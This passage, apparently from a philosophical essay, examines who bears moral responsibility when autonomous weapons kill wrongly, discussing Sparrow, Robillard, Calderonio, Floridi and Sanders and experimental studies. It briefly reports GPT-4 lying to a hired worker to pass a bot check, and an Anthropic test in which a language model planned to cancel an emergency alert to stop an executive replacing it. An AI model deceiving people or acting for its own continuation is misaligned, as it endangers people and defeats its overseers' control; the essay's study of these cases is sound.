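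Matthias moves too quickly from the claim that a machine's behaviour is unpredictable to the claim that its makers are blameless. A man who owns a vicious dog cannot predict which child it will bite, but he deserves blame if he lets it loose in a playground, because he only had to foresee the kind of harm. His argument is stronger for a machine that keeps learning in service, since it may have changed after it was tested. Engineers who freeze a recogniser's parameters before a flight know that they are sending up the version they tested, although it may still encounter something the tests did not include, such as a lorry full of drainage pipes.

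The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* presents Matthias's argument as the claim that the less people can control a technology, the less we can reasonably hold them responsible for it. This version is easier to defend, but it doesn't imply that people with reduced control are free of all blame.

### The surrendering soldiers

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) makes the best-known argument for a responsibility gap in war. Sparrow imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The aircraft is working properly and its orders were clear. It understood the situation and had a reason for attacking, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks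 who should stand trial when the aircraft does it.

He thinks the programmers deserve blame only if they were negligent. They may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the army took on the risk by using it. More importantly, a weapon that learns from experience may make choices that its programmers could neither predict nor control. He compares blaming them for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

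Sparrow thinks that the more autonomous a weapon is, the more unfair it is to blame the commander who sent it, even though the commander seems a better candidate for blame. He agrees that an officer who fires artillery is responsible for shells that land off target, because the officer accepted that risk. But when a weapon really chooses its own targets, he thinks the commander's orders only influence what it does, so punishing the commander means punishing someone for decisions that he or she did not control.

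The remaining candidate for blame is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that nobody can punish a thing that cannot suffer, and that the suffering must be real enough for us to feel remorse if we punished the wrong machine. He sees no prospect of a machine that could suffer this way. If engineers did build one, it would have the moral standing of a person, so an army would save no lives by sending it to war in place of soldiers.

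Sparrow thinks an army can fight justly only if someone can answer for the deaths it causes, and that otherwise it treats its enemies like vermin. He adds that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He accepts that some accidents in war are nobody's fault, but he objects to a weapon whose killings would typically leave nobody responsible. In his view, an army that uses one must wrong either its victims, by holding no one responsible for their deaths, or the officer it picks to take the blame.

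Sparrow thinks keeping a human in the loop would not fully solve the problem. He describes a fighter pilot whose computer interprets the radar and displays icons for friend and foe, and asks whether the pilot is responsible for trusting a wrong icon. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had been in much the same position four years before he wrote.

Sparrow's reason for excusing the commander is the weakest part of his argument. As he points out, armies buy smart weapons because they expect them to hit the right target more reliably than shells do, so unpredictability cannot be what sets these weapons apart. Instead, he argues that the decision is not the commander's because an autonomous weapon "could" attack a target other than the intended one, in a sense that he admits must remain somewhat mysterious.

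Sparrow also concedes that existing autonomous weapons are comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray. By his reasoning, whoever launched the drones at Bakhmut and Zaporizhzhia cannot use the weapons' autonomy as an excuse. The responsibility gap he describes concerns more sophisticated machines, which he compares with child soldiers.

Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reject the excuse even for those machines. They point out that it is negligent to give a learner driver the car keys and let the learner drive alone, even if the learner is nearly competent. They argue that people who arm a nearly autonomous robot and send it out likewise remain responsible for its unjust killings.

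### Robillard's dilemma

The philosopher Michael Robillard goes further and denies that a troubling gap could exist at all. The full argument comes from Robillard (2017), in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, and he restated it in a blog post, *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*. In steps, it runs:

1. A weapon either is an agent in the morally relevant sense, meaning that it can guide itself by moral reasons and bear responsibility, or it is not.
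2. Suppose it is not an agent. If people who helped to make or use it knew, or should have known, what harm they were contributing to, and could have acted otherwise, they are to blame to that extent.
3. If no rational person could have foreseen the harm, the death was a genuine accident. Morally, it is like any other death from an unforeseeable equipment failure.
4. Suppose instead that the weapon is an agent. Then the weapon itself bears responsibility, in proportion to its autonomy.
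5. So either someone bears the blame or the death was an accident for which nobody deserves any.

Steps 2 and 3 apply the usual control and knowledge conditions. Step 1 treats agency as all or nothing, although some philosophers think it comes in degrees.

Robillard believes that weapons are not agents. He sees an autonomous weapon as a social institution whose decision procedures run as software, and thinks it makes no moral difference whether a chip or an office full of workers carries them out. If clerks following printed rules for picking targets sent a missile to a hospital, we would ask who wrote the rules, who checked them and who decided to rely on them. Robillard would ask the same about a drone. In *The ‘Killer Robots’ Are Us*, he doubts that learning machines are complex enough to have agency beyond these human arrangements.

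The office comparison fits the Patriot well because people wrote its rules for recognising missiles. It fits a trained recogniser less well, because clerks could in principle do the recogniser's arithmetic by hand, but neither they nor their managers would learn from it what rule they were following. Robillard could reply that an institution is responsible for relying on a procedure it doesn't understand. That is a good reply if the institution had any reason to distrust the procedure, such as the recogniser not having been tested.

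He also worries that talk of a gap encourages engineers and officers to stop asking whether they or their colleagues were at fault. They might well welcome the excuse. But a belief can have bad effects and still be true, so this worry is not evidence against a gap.

### When everyone is slightly careless

Robillard's argument works best when one person is seriously at fault or when nobody is, but many disasters fit neither case.

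Suppose a bad strike happens only if four people all miss the error: the engineer who chooses the training pictures, the tester, the planner who marks out the area and the officer who approves the flight. Working carefully, each would miss one error in ten. If their mistakes are independent, together they would let through 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one error in 10,000. If all four are tired and each misses two in ten, they would let through 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 16 in 10,000.

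Ordinary care by everyone would have prevented 15 out of every 16 of these strikes, so the deaths are not true accidents. Yet nobody did anything worse than miss one extra error in ten. Under Step 2, each of the four deserves a little blame for carelessness, but four small faults do not obviously add up to the blame a person would deserve for recklessly killing someone.

Robillard accepts that a weapon's output may not match what any of its contributors intended. He attributes this to the blind spots of collective action in general, not to the machine's autonomy. He is right that robots did not create the problem, because it could arise with the forty contractors and their missile battery even if every line of their code were an explicit rule. But a victim's family still cannot find anyone whose fault is in proportion to their loss.

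His best reply would be to blame a fifth person, whoever arranged the four checks. That person should have known that tired people miss things, and could have foreseen the sixteenfold increase even though none of the four could. This reply will often succeed within one army, where it moves the blame up the hierarchy. It is less convincing when no one is in charge of the whole chain. Nobody supervised both the engineers who designed Nvidia's module and the crew that launched the drone at Zaporizhzhia.

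A reader who commented on Robillard's post suggested that even if there is no responsibility gap in principle, there may still be one in practice. So many people are involved between the training of a weapon and its firing that it becomes very hard to measure what each contributed. The strike on Zaporizhzhia already shows this problem, because a long chain of people contributed to it.

Müller (2016), in *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News*, expects robots to narrow the responsibility gap because they can record everything they do and every instruction they receive, whereas investigators often cannot establish who was to blame for killings by human soldiers. This is plausible for robots that are recovered after a mission, but less so for drones that explode when they reach their target, because the explosion could destroy the records.

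Matthias now also sees a problem of power. He told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore rules. This differs from his original complaint, because people who escape blame through wealth may still deserve it.

### Failures that society tolerates

Simpson and Müller accept that some killings by robots would leave nobody to blame, but deny that this is a sufficient reason to ban the weapons. They begin with the example of a bridge that collapses. If a driver took a seven-ton lorry over it when it was marked for five tons, the driver is responsible. If the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is responsible, and probably the inspector too. But if the cause was a flood of a kind expected once in 300 years, nobody is to blame, because making the bridge strong enough to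 survive it would have taken money from better uses.

They call the degree of reliability that a system ought to have its tolerance level. For some products, one failure cannot show whether the product meets that level. Suppose a malaria drug is acceptable if it causes hallucinations in no more than 1 patient in 1,000. When one patient hallucinates, only the rate among many patients can show whether the drug is too dangerous. If the rate is acceptable, the company may still owe that patient compensation, but it did nothing wrong by selling the drug.

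Simpson and Müller apply the same reasoning to weapons. Public authorities should set a standard, engineers should build to it, and commanders should use the weapon only in the conditions it was approved for. Anyone who fails in these duties is to blame for the resulting deaths. But if everyone meets them, it might be permissible to use a robot that attacks, say, one non-combatant for every 100 combatants, and nobody would be to blame for the non-combatants' deaths. Those victims had a right not to be attacked, but on this view nobody acted wrongly in overriding it.

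An obvious objection is that patients choose to take a drug and hope to benefit from it, whereas civilians never agreed to face the robot, and the benefit seems to go to the soldiers who can stay at home. Simpson and Müller reply that the right comparison is with a war fought entirely by people, not with peace. Villagers below a new dam face a danger they did not face before, but they are safer overall if the dam is less likely to drown them than the floods it prevents.

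They therefore require that the robots put civilians at less risk than an all-human army would, and that the risk be as low as technology allows. They also hold that precautions should aim at the safety of each affected person, so lowering the total risk is not always enough. A drone that made fewer mistakes than soldiers in open country but more in towns might save lives overall, but people in the towns could fairly object that the army had made them less safe for the sake of others.

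The two sides are closer than they appear. Sparrow accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault, and Müller, writing alone, concedes that a weapon would be unacceptable if it frequently left nobody responsible. They disagree largely about how often that would happen, which nobody outside the armies can say.

This also limits who can use the tolerance argument. An army that tests an experimental drone over a city cannot excuse a death as part of a tolerated failure rate, because it does not yet know the rate.

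### Five wrongful strikes

Suppose an army has properly tested a drone that attacks the wrong target once in every 1,000 attacks, and a commander approves 5,000 attacks. She should expect 5,000 × 1/1,000 = 5 attacks on the wrong target. If the errors are independent, the chance of having none is 0.999^5,000, or about 0.7 per cent. Yet before any single attack, she can be 99.9 per cent confident that the drone will hit the right target.

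The commander therefore foresaw roughly how many wrongful strikes there would be, but not who the victims would be. It isn't obvious whether this meets the knowledge condition for blame. A man who scatters mines in a market can't escape blame by saying he didn't know who would step on them. But a minister who approves a useful new motorway isn't to blame for every fatal crash on it, even though some crashes are foreseeable. The difference is whether they had a good enough reason to impose the risk and whether they did what they could to reduce it.

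A commander can usually do a lot to reduce the risk that an autonomous weapon will harm civilians. In *The Soldier's Share*, Schieman gives the example of Captor, an American sea mine of the 1970s that listened for Soviet submarines and launched a torpedo at them. He says that every system has an error rate, as human soldiers do, and that the navy was responsible for laying the mines where they would endanger few civilian ships. He thinks more sophisticated weapons will increase the commander's duty of foresight, because their limitations will be harder to identify.

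Blame for imposing the risk can be separated from blame for each death. Blame for the risk depends on what the commander knew and did before the launches, not on luck. Another commander who used the same drone with the same care might get three wrongful strikes or seven, but would deserve the same blame for approving the campaign.

Schieman makes a similar point about Steven Green, an American private in Iraq who took part in the rape and murder of a fourteen-year-old girl and killed her parents and six-year-old sister. Green had earlier told an army combat stress team that he wanted to kill Iraqis. Schieman argues that Green's superiors might have been negligent in leaving him on duty even if he had never killed the family.

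Blame for each death is harder to establish. If the commander met Simpson and Müller's conditions, then on their view she is not to blame for any of the five wrongful strikes. But suppose she failed to meet them because she refused to wait a day for a software update that would have cut the error rate to 1 in 5,000. With the update, she should have expected one wrongful strike instead of five, so her refusal added four to the expected number. She is plainly to blame for that extra risk.

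But a family may ask whether she is to blame for their son's death in particular. If nothing more is known about the strike that killed him, the best answer is that there is a four in five chance the update would have saved him. A record of what the software detected might settle the question. If the update taught the drone to recognise lorries carrying pipes, and the son was driving one, she is to blame for his death as well as for the risk.

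Safer attacks can still lead to more wrongful strikes if an army launches more of them. Suppose drones make 1 error in every 1,000 attacks and piloted aircraft make 2. An army that can afford only 1,000 piloted attacks should expect two wrongful strikes. If it launches 5,000 drone attacks because they are cheaper, it should expect five. Simpson and Müller compare the risks from an army's operations as a whole, so by their standard the drone campaign fails unless the extra attacks spare civilians in some other way, such as by ending the war sooner.

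Sparrow would probably find even a well-run campaign unsatisfactory, because the victims' relatives are entitled to a reason for each death. The commander can explain why she accepted about five wrongful strikes, but her only explanation for why the drone hit this lorry is that the software mistook it for a launcher. An artillery officer has no better explanation for where a stray shell landed, yet Sparrow is willing to hold that officer responsible. He would need to show why the drone's victims are owed more.

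### Control at the moment of launch

The commander in this example had no control over the drone once it was in the air. In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich argues that this does not excuse her. He observes that the case for a responsibility gap assumes that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon inflicts harm, and he rejects that assumption. In his view, superiors can be morally responsible because they are in command. The idea is familiar from cases with human subordinates, where a general can be responsible for an attack he orders even though he does not aim the rifles.

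More recently, Calderonio (2025) argued in *The Start Button Problem* that all of the control lies in switching the machine on. He begins with a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight to persuade a hired worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. The testers had nudged it but had not told it to lie. Calderonio asks whether a lie that nobody ordered makes the machine an agent.

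To show that it does not, Calderonio imagines a fully automated car factory that runs only when someone presses a start button. One day a part is missing, and the robots make a substitute from other parts, which changes the car's design. Nobody asked for this, but he regards it as the program carrying out its task, because the designers built in the ability to adapt. Unlike a person woken by an alarm clock, who can stay in bed, the factory cannot refuse to start. It also doesn't outgrow human control like the children in Sparrow's comparison, because someone has to press the button for every new cycle.

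Calderonio applies this to an autonomous weapon that kills the wrong person. The commander could have left it switched off, which meets the control condition. The commander also knew that a weapon acting by itself might make mistakes, which meets the knowledge condition. He concludes that whoever presses the button takes full responsibility for the result.

That conclusion is too strong. When Calderonio first describes the redesigned car, he writes that blaming the person at the button entirely "may be too much", because that person could neither foresee nor control the change. He never quite explains why full responsibility becomes fair later. Nothing would have happened if nobody had pressed the button, but the same is true of the engineers' work and even the commander's birth, so being a necessary cause isn't enough for full blame. Blame depends mainly on foresight, and knowing that a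 machine might make some mistake is very little foresight. Careful drivers know that cars sometimes kill people, and that knowledge alone doesn't make them fully to blame for a fatal accident.

The photography drone is a difficult case for Calderonio's argument. Its operator pressed a start button knowing that software has faults. If that were enough for blame, the operator would be fully responsible for the harm to the technician on the radio mast, although nobody had warned of such a danger. The argument is much stronger for a drone carrying a warhead, because anyone who launches one should think about who might be in the way.

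Calderonio is inclined to hold the person responsible even for harm that appears months or years after the launch, but he admits that this does not fit easily with the usual ideas of intent, fault and causation. Land mines have long raised the same problem without any artificial intelligence.

Some writers think moral responsibility requires more than an initial choice. *Meaningful human command (2023)*, a paper on how commanders could give autonomous weapons instructions in advance, lists the usual requirements, which include knowledge of the circumstances and the capacity to act as events unfold. The unit near Bakhmut reportedly had neither once its drones began to search. But that is a poor excuse if the unit chose to fight that way, just as not seeing a pedestrian is a poor excuse for a driver who shut his eyes.

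The excuse is better for a junior soldier who launches a weapon under orders after the army has trained them to trust it. That soldier may not be the person most at fault, but the same paper warns that they can become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a failure in a complicated system as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

HCSS (2025), a think tank in The Hague, suggests a different argument for a ban, that people keep some control over autonomous weapons but this control is not meaningful because it is not morally acceptable. HCSS calls the argument disputable. But the argument avoids Sparrow's problem with the commander, because a critic who accepts it can say that the commander is responsible for launching the weapon and should not have launched it.

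### Agreeing to take the blame

In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015), Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything done in a war. They suggest that where nobody clearly deserves the blame, a person of sufficiently high rank could agree beforehand to be responsible for whatever an autonomous weapon does, even with no other link to its actions. They call this "blank check" responsibility and regard it as a burden that comes with a prestigious office.

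Under the proposal, the victims' families would know who had accepted responsibility. A general asked to sign for the drone would also have a strong reason to read the test results, and perhaps to refuse. If the general signed and ignored a warning, the ordinary conditions for blame would apply, and there would be no need to rely on the general's agreement to accept blame for whatever the drone did.

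The hard case is a general who checks everything and still loses five lorry drivers to errors nobody could have prevented. The general can apologise, resign or accept a punishment, but agreeing to take the blame does not make a careful person guilty, any more than offering to go to prison for her son's theft makes a mother a thief. Volunteering weakens Sparrow's objection that the punishment would be unfair, but does not remove it. Schieman is less troubled by the objection. He argues that command has always imposed heavy burdens, and that if holding commanders to account for their weapons seems unfair, then "so much the worse for fairness". That may be a sensible rule for deciding who should lose their command, but it cannot show that they deserved to lose it.

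## Whether the weapon itself can be blamed

When no engineer, officer or general deserves the blame for a death, only the weapon is left to blame. Boots ruled it out because drones are non-sentient tools, and people who say that guns don't kill people rule out the gun for much the same reason. Philosophers of technology have debated that slogan for decades, and their arguments are a useful place to start, although a gun, unlike an autonomous weapon, doesn't select its target.

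### What a gun adds

Joseph Pitt, a philosopher of technology, defended the slogan in an essay named after it. He holds that values lie in people, not in the things they make. According to Miller's *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, Pitt reasons that if an artefact contained values in any interesting sense, people could find them by examining it, but they can't.

Pitt uses the example of low bridges over the parkways of Long Island. The planner Robert Moses is said to have built them low to stop buses, and the Black passengers who relied on buses, from reaching the beaches. Historians dispute the story. Pitt argues that even if it is true, the blueprint shows the bridge's height only as a number, beside other numbers such as the depth of the roadbed, with nothing to mark any of them as racist.

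Miller replies that we can find the value by asking why a feature is there. If the feature serves a purpose that favours some people or outcomes over others, and has no other reasonable justification, the object embodies that preference. City benches with high bars between the seats are an example, because the bars keep homeless people from lying down.

A weapon that selects targets meets Pitt's challenge better than a bridge does. The investigators in Zaporizhzhia say they could read the drone's target types in the code of a captured module, and such a list records what somebody thought worth destroying. Pitt could answer that a shopping list also records preferences without having any. That seems right, and Miller's principle doesn't justify blaming the weapon either, since a bench with a hostile design is not itself guilty of hostility. The principle does give a reason to blame the people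 who chose the target types, even if they left the project long before the drone flew.

In *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans*, a chapter of his book *Pandora's Hope*, the French sociologist Bruno Latour argues that the gun lobby and its opponents both make the mistake of treating the characters of the person and the gun as already fixed. An angry person who wants to injure an enemy may want to kill once they are holding a gun. Neither the person nor the gun had that aim before, so Latour treats the two together as a new actor, a "citizen-gun", and divides responsibility for the action between them. He similarly attributes flying to the U.S. Air Force rather than to its B-52s.

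A gun seems to change some people more than others. Miller carried an M-16 rifle for about three years in a non-combat military job, and says it felt like a heavy broomstick. He contrasts this with Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx, felt like a superhero and knew he would pull the trigger sooner or later. Latour can accept both reports, because he thinks the effect depends on everything else in the person's life.

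Autonomous weapons can change their users' aims in this way too. A unit with piloted drones has to look for one truck at a time, but drones that search by themselves allow it to set out to kill everything inside a boundary, as the unit near Bakhmut reportedly did. The drones also select who dies, which no gun does. Latour's account describes such an attack better than Pitt's, in which the weapon only carries out what people already wanted.

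But Latour's account describes causal responsibility. He would also describe the gun as a trigger, a spring and a firing pin, and we don't blame the spring even though it helps cause the shot. To decide whether any part of the combination deserves blame, we need a test for moral agency.

### Tests for a moral agent

Philosophers have proposed several such tests, which are worth trying on two machines. One is a drone like those reported from Zaporizhzhia, which follows a route, looks for a type of object and dives on it. The other is the language model from Anthropic's experiment, which handled a firm's email and could cancel an emergency alert to stop an executive from replacing it.

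The easiest test to pass comes from Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*. They ask for three things:

- **Interactivity:** the system changes its state in response to a stimulus.
- **Autonomy:** it can also change its state without one, as an alarm clock does.
- **Adaptability:** it can change the rules by which its state changes.

The drone responds to its camera and starts its search without a signal from anyone, so it meets the first two criteria, interactivity and autonomy. If its engineers froze the recogniser before take-off, it fails the third, adaptability. But if they retrain the recogniser every few flights, an enemy soldier who watched the drones for months would see their rules change. Floridi and Sanders accept that whether something is an agent depends on the "level of abstraction", which is the set of features the observer chooses to track.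 The drone can therefore be an agent under one description and not under another. That would be unacceptable in a test for guilt, which should not depend on how someone describes the accused.

The email model more easily counts as an agent because it answers messages, takes further steps between them, and changes its plans after reading something new. Floridi and Sanders call an agent good if all its actions stay within some threshold, and evil if any of them crosses it. If the threshold is that nobody dies, cancelling a single alert would make the model evil by this definition.

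Floridi and Sanders deliberately separate evil from responsibility, and their agents need no free will or mental states. Animals and organisations can qualify. A heating system that learns a household's habits could also qualify, and it would be evil in their sense if it once let a pensioner freeze. This sounds absurd only because "evil" normally implies guilt. Their category is useful for practical decisions, such as grounding a type of drone that keeps hitting lorries, even before anyone has worked out who is at fault. It cannot fill a responsibility gap, because they designed it to leave out blame.

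Deborah Johnson, in *Computer systems* (2006), sets a much harder test. She takes five conditions from the standard philosophical account of action:

1. The agent has mental states, such as beliefs and desires, and one of them is an intending to act.
2. The agent does something outwardly, such as moving its body.
3. The internal states cause that movement.
4. The movement has an effect on the world.
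5. The effect falls on someone it can help or harm.

The drone satisfies the last four conditions, but not the first, when a match in its software makes it dive and the explosion kills someone. Johnson argues that computers have no mental states, and that even if we described them as having some, they would still lack intendings to act, which come from an agent's freedom. Ganascia and colleagues similarly object to the phrase "killer robot", which suggests a machine that intends to kill and is aware of it. They point out that nobody speaks of a "killer missile" when a missile kills someone.

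The email model is a harder case because it had a goal and, in many runs, wrote out a plan in which the executive was an obstacle. Treating that plan as an intention is useful for predicting what the model will do next. Johnson can still say that the model did not choose freely, and better planning would not refute her, because her condition is about freedom rather than skill. That also makes the condition hard to check. Many philosophers think that human choices have causes too, so she would need to explain which kinds of causes leave a choice free.

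Johnson still considers computers part of morality because, unlike rocks and storms, people build them on purpose. When someone acts with a machine, she thinks the designer, the artefact and the user all contribute to the action, and all three are open to moral evaluation. On her view, an investigator should examine a drone's target list as closely as its crew's orders, but only the people can be guilty.

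Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser proposed a different requirement in 2015. They argued that a soldier's reasons for acting matter morally, and that a machine cannot act for the right reasons. They imagine a racist who joins an army because he longs to kill members of the enemy's ethnic group. He obeys every rule and attacks only lawful targets, but there is still something wrong with sending him to fight.

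The matching drone acts for no reasons. The planning drone in the recall example comes closer, since a large enough penalty makes it obey, but it obeys only because disobeying would lower its score. That is not the right reason, just as avoiding a fine would not be the right reason for a person to spare a technician.

The racist soldier is an imperfect comparison because his hatred is what disturbs us, and the drone has none. A fairer comparison would be a soldier who feels nothing and kills lawfully because it is his job. Many people would find him disturbing too, though probably less so. Purves and his colleagues were asking whether to delegate killing to machines, not whom to blame afterwards. But their condition also matters to blame, because people blame someone for ignoring a reason that he could have acted on. Neither drone could have acted on the thought that the technician had a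 life to lose.

### Punishing a machine

Sparrow thinks the machine cannot be blamed, because blame makes sense only where punishment is possible and a machine cannot suffer. He considers docking any wages the robot earned, locking it up, restricting it through its software, sending shocks through the electrodes with which it senses damage, and destroying it. These measures might satisfy a wish for revenge, but he doubts that they would be punishment.

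He gives the example of a grieving relative who asks whether the robot has suffered enough. Saying that its gears are short of oil, or that it can no longer play chess online, would not answer the question.

Engineers speak of penalising a program, but the penalty in the recall example is only a subtraction from a score and leaves nobody worse off. Reprogramming a drone after a bad strike may prevent another. If prevention were all we wanted from punishment, a software update would be enough, and we would not need to decide whether the drone was guilty.

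Sparrow's argument depends on his assumption that punishment has to make the offender suffer, but courts punish companies with fines, and companies feel nothing. He could answer that a fine hurts the shareholders. In that case the court is punishing people through the company, and it could punish a drone's owners in the same way by confiscating the drone. People also blame the dead, who can't be punished. So showing that a machine can't be punished doesn't by itself show that it is blameless. The tests of Johnson and of Purves and his colleagues give better grounds for that conclusion.

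People will still want to punish someone even if philosophers think that wish is misdirected. In 2016 the legal philosopher John Danaher argued that people who suffer a wrong look for someone who deserves punishment. He predicted that as robots cause more harm, people will often find that the robot is not a suitable target for punishment and that its makers and users have not done enough to deserve it. He called this a retribution gap, and warned that angry people may punish a scapegoat or lose respect for a legal system that gives them no one to punish.

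People have punished objects before. In England, a coroner's jury could declare an object that had killed someone a deodand, and its owner had to give it up or pay its value. In the 1840s, juries began to set large sums on railway engines after fatal crashes. The railway companies had to pay these sums, even though the juries had named the engines, and Parliament abolished deodands in 1846.

Danaher also saw the retribution gap as an opportunity, because it might lead societies to rely less on retribution. That may be possible for accidents with delivery robots, but it seems much less likely in war, where both sides usually hate each other before any drones are used. He is also predicting what people will want, not what anyone deserves. A family's anger is a good reason to investigate a strike and explain it, but it does not make a drone or a careful officer guilty.

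### Between a tool and a person

Robillard holds that a weapon either is or is not an agent in the morally relevant sense, and calls anything in between a "weird moral chimera". Sparrow thinks there are cases in between, and that children are one example.

Sparrow's example is the child soldier. A twelve-year-old with a rifle makes decisions that the commander does not control, yet is too young to bear full blame for them. Sparrow adds that the trouble is that the child may choose otherwise, not that the child is unreliable, since sending a child to kill a particular person might succeed more often than dropping a bomb from a great height. When child armies fought in Angola and Liberia, he writes, no one was in control, and civilians died without anyone being responsible.

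That last claim is hard to accept, because the adults who armed the children were responsible for a great deal. In 2012, in its first conviction, the International Criminal Court found Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, guilty of recruiting children under 15 and using them to fight. The charges did not cover the killings the children carried out, so a commander can be gravely guilty of arming someone while the blame for each death stays unsettled. The same division appeared with the commander who approved 5,000 drone attacks.

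Sparrow describes a middle range of autonomy in which a machine is too autonomous for its actions to count as those of whoever set it going, but not autonomous enough to answer for them itself. Suppose, purely for illustration, that autonomy runs from 0 to 10, that commanders lose responsibility above 4 and that machines gain it above 8. Between 4 and 8, nobody is responsible. Robillard avoids this gap by saying that a weapon with real autonomy would bear responsibility in direct proportion to it, as if the machine gained whatever the commander lost. But a commander's responsibility depends on foresight and control, while a machine's depends on whether it can act on moral reasons, so a machine can reduce the commander's control without becoming responsible itself.

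Robillard's argument is stronger when he calls unforeseeable harms accidents. "Accident" seems the wrong word when a child soldier shoots a prisoner, because the child wronged the prisoner and partly understood it, but it is less clearly wrong for a machine. A fox that gets into a henhouse kills on purpose, yet the farmer blames only whoever left the gate open. A planning drone that knocks down a radio mast is like the fox. Better planning would make the drone more dangerous, but it would resemble the child only if it understood, at least in part, that killing the technician was wrong.

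Agency may well come in degrees, as it does while a child grows up, but autonomy is a poor measure of it. Today's drones have little of the agency that matters for blame, however long they fly without an operator.

Organisations are the other candidate for a middle position. The philosopher Christian List has argued that companies and states can be agents in their own right and are the best model for thinking about artificial agents. A hypothetical committee of three officers shows how a group can reach a decision that is not simply the decision of its members. The committee approves a strike only if the target is a launcher and the area is free of civilians, and settles each question by majority vote.

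| | Is it a launcher? | Is the area clear? | Would approve the strike alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First officer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second officer | Yes | No | No |
| Third officer | No | Yes | No |
| Committee | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, by its rules |

The committee orders the strike although two of its three members think it should not happen. If civilians die, the second officer can truthfully say he voted against the claim that the area was clear, and the third can say she never believed there was a launcher. It makes sense to say that the committee decided, and to criticise its rules.

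This is a problem for Robillard, who compares an autonomous weapon to an institution to show that it is not an agent. If institutions can be agents, the comparison no longer shows this, but it doesn't follow that the weapon is an agent. For List, an agent that is fit to bear responsibility must be able to make moral judgements and act on them. The committee can do so because its members can hear a complaint, recognise that it is justified and change the voting rule. A drone has no members, and the people who could change its rules work for the manufacturer or the army, where Robillard would look for the responsible people anyway.

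Robillard also argues that if the weapon really were an agent, it would have rights or interests as well as responsibilities. Turning it off, reprogramming it or making it fight our wars could then be a serious wrong. An army that blamed a drone would have to ask whether the drone had a claim against being scrapped for parts.

Young children and companies weaken this link between responsibility and rights. Young children have rights without full responsibility. Companies can owe damages, but nobody thinks that dissolving one is like killing a person. A machine might therefore have some duties without a right to stay switched on. The link is more convincing for full moral blame, since a being that understood why it was wrong to kill the technician would probably also understand what it meant to be sent on a one-way flight.

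### Personhood as a set of duties

Joel Leibo, who led the experiment with the apple pickers, would set aside the question of what a machine really is. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, a later paper by Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society gives to something because doing so solves a problem. A society could grant these separately, for example by letting an AI system sign contracts and face sanctions without giving it a vote or deciding whether it is conscious.

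They cite two legal precedents. A court can arrest a ship that has caused damage and, if the owners do not appear, sell it to pay the claim. Lawmakers allowed this because they needed a defendant within reach when the owner might be abroad or hidden behind a chain of companies, not because they thought ships had minds. In 2017, New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person to recognise what the local Māori owe to a river they regard as an ancestor. Unlike the ship, which mainly has duties, the river is mainly owed duties by others.

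Leibo and colleagues apply the model of the ship to an AI system that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it does harm, there may be no person to sue, but a court could seize its money or "arrest" its software. This only works if the system is "addressable", meaning it has a stable identity, perhaps in a public register, so that others can find it and hold it to its duties.

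A well-known objection is that such a legal person could shield the people who made it. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant raised it in 2017, after the European Parliament suggested the status of "electronic person" for advanced robots. Suppose a manufacturer registers the targeting software of each drone as a separate legal person and gives it $50,000. A drone kills a family, and a court awards the relatives $2 million. If the relatives can claim only against the software, they receive 2.5 per cent of the award, and the manufacturer avoids paying the other $1.95 million.

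Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring enough insurance, or by letting the relatives sue the manufacturer as well. But if the relatives can sue the manufacturer, there is little reason to make the drone a legal person. Arresting a ship works partly because the ship is valuable and its owner will pay to get it back. It might also be worth arresting an ownerless AI system that has its own money, but an attack drone is cheap and is usually destroyed in the strike.

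The proposal also addresses a different question from the one a bereaved family asks. Leibo and his colleagues follow the pragmatist philosophers, who judge an idea by its usefulness rather than by whether it matches some deeper reality. They can say that naming the machine as the defendant is useful if it gets the relatives compensated. But an army that can blame its drone has less reason to ask what its officers knew, an effect Robillard also fears from talk of a responsibility gap.

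## Whom people blame in experiments

Sparrow thought that most people would be reluctant to hold a robot morally responsible for a death. Psychologists can test this by giving different groups versions of a short story about a death that differ in one detail, such as whether a person or a machine flew the aircraft. If readers are assigned to the groups at random, a large difference between the groups' answers probably comes from that detail.

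### Sparrow's bombing, with and without a human pilot

In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen (2024) turned Sparrow's example into such a test. They recruited 398 people online in the United States, Japan and Germany, and kept the 307 who passed checks on attention, reading time and native language. In their story, General Smith sends an aircraft to attack an enemy metal factory, and the pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers, killing them all. Some participants read that the pilot was Woods, an experienced human, and the others that it was EMEX2, an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions". Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how wrong the bombing was and how responsible the pilot and the general were for the deaths.

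Both groups thought the bombing about equally wrong but assigned moral responsibility differently. The table gives the differences as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two groups' average ratings divided by the typical spread of individual ratings.

| Country | Participants | How much more responsible the human pilot was than the robot pilot (*d*) | How much more responsible the general was for sending the robot than for sending the human (*d*) |
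|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 103 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Japan | 87 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Germany | 117 | 1.22 | 0.73 |

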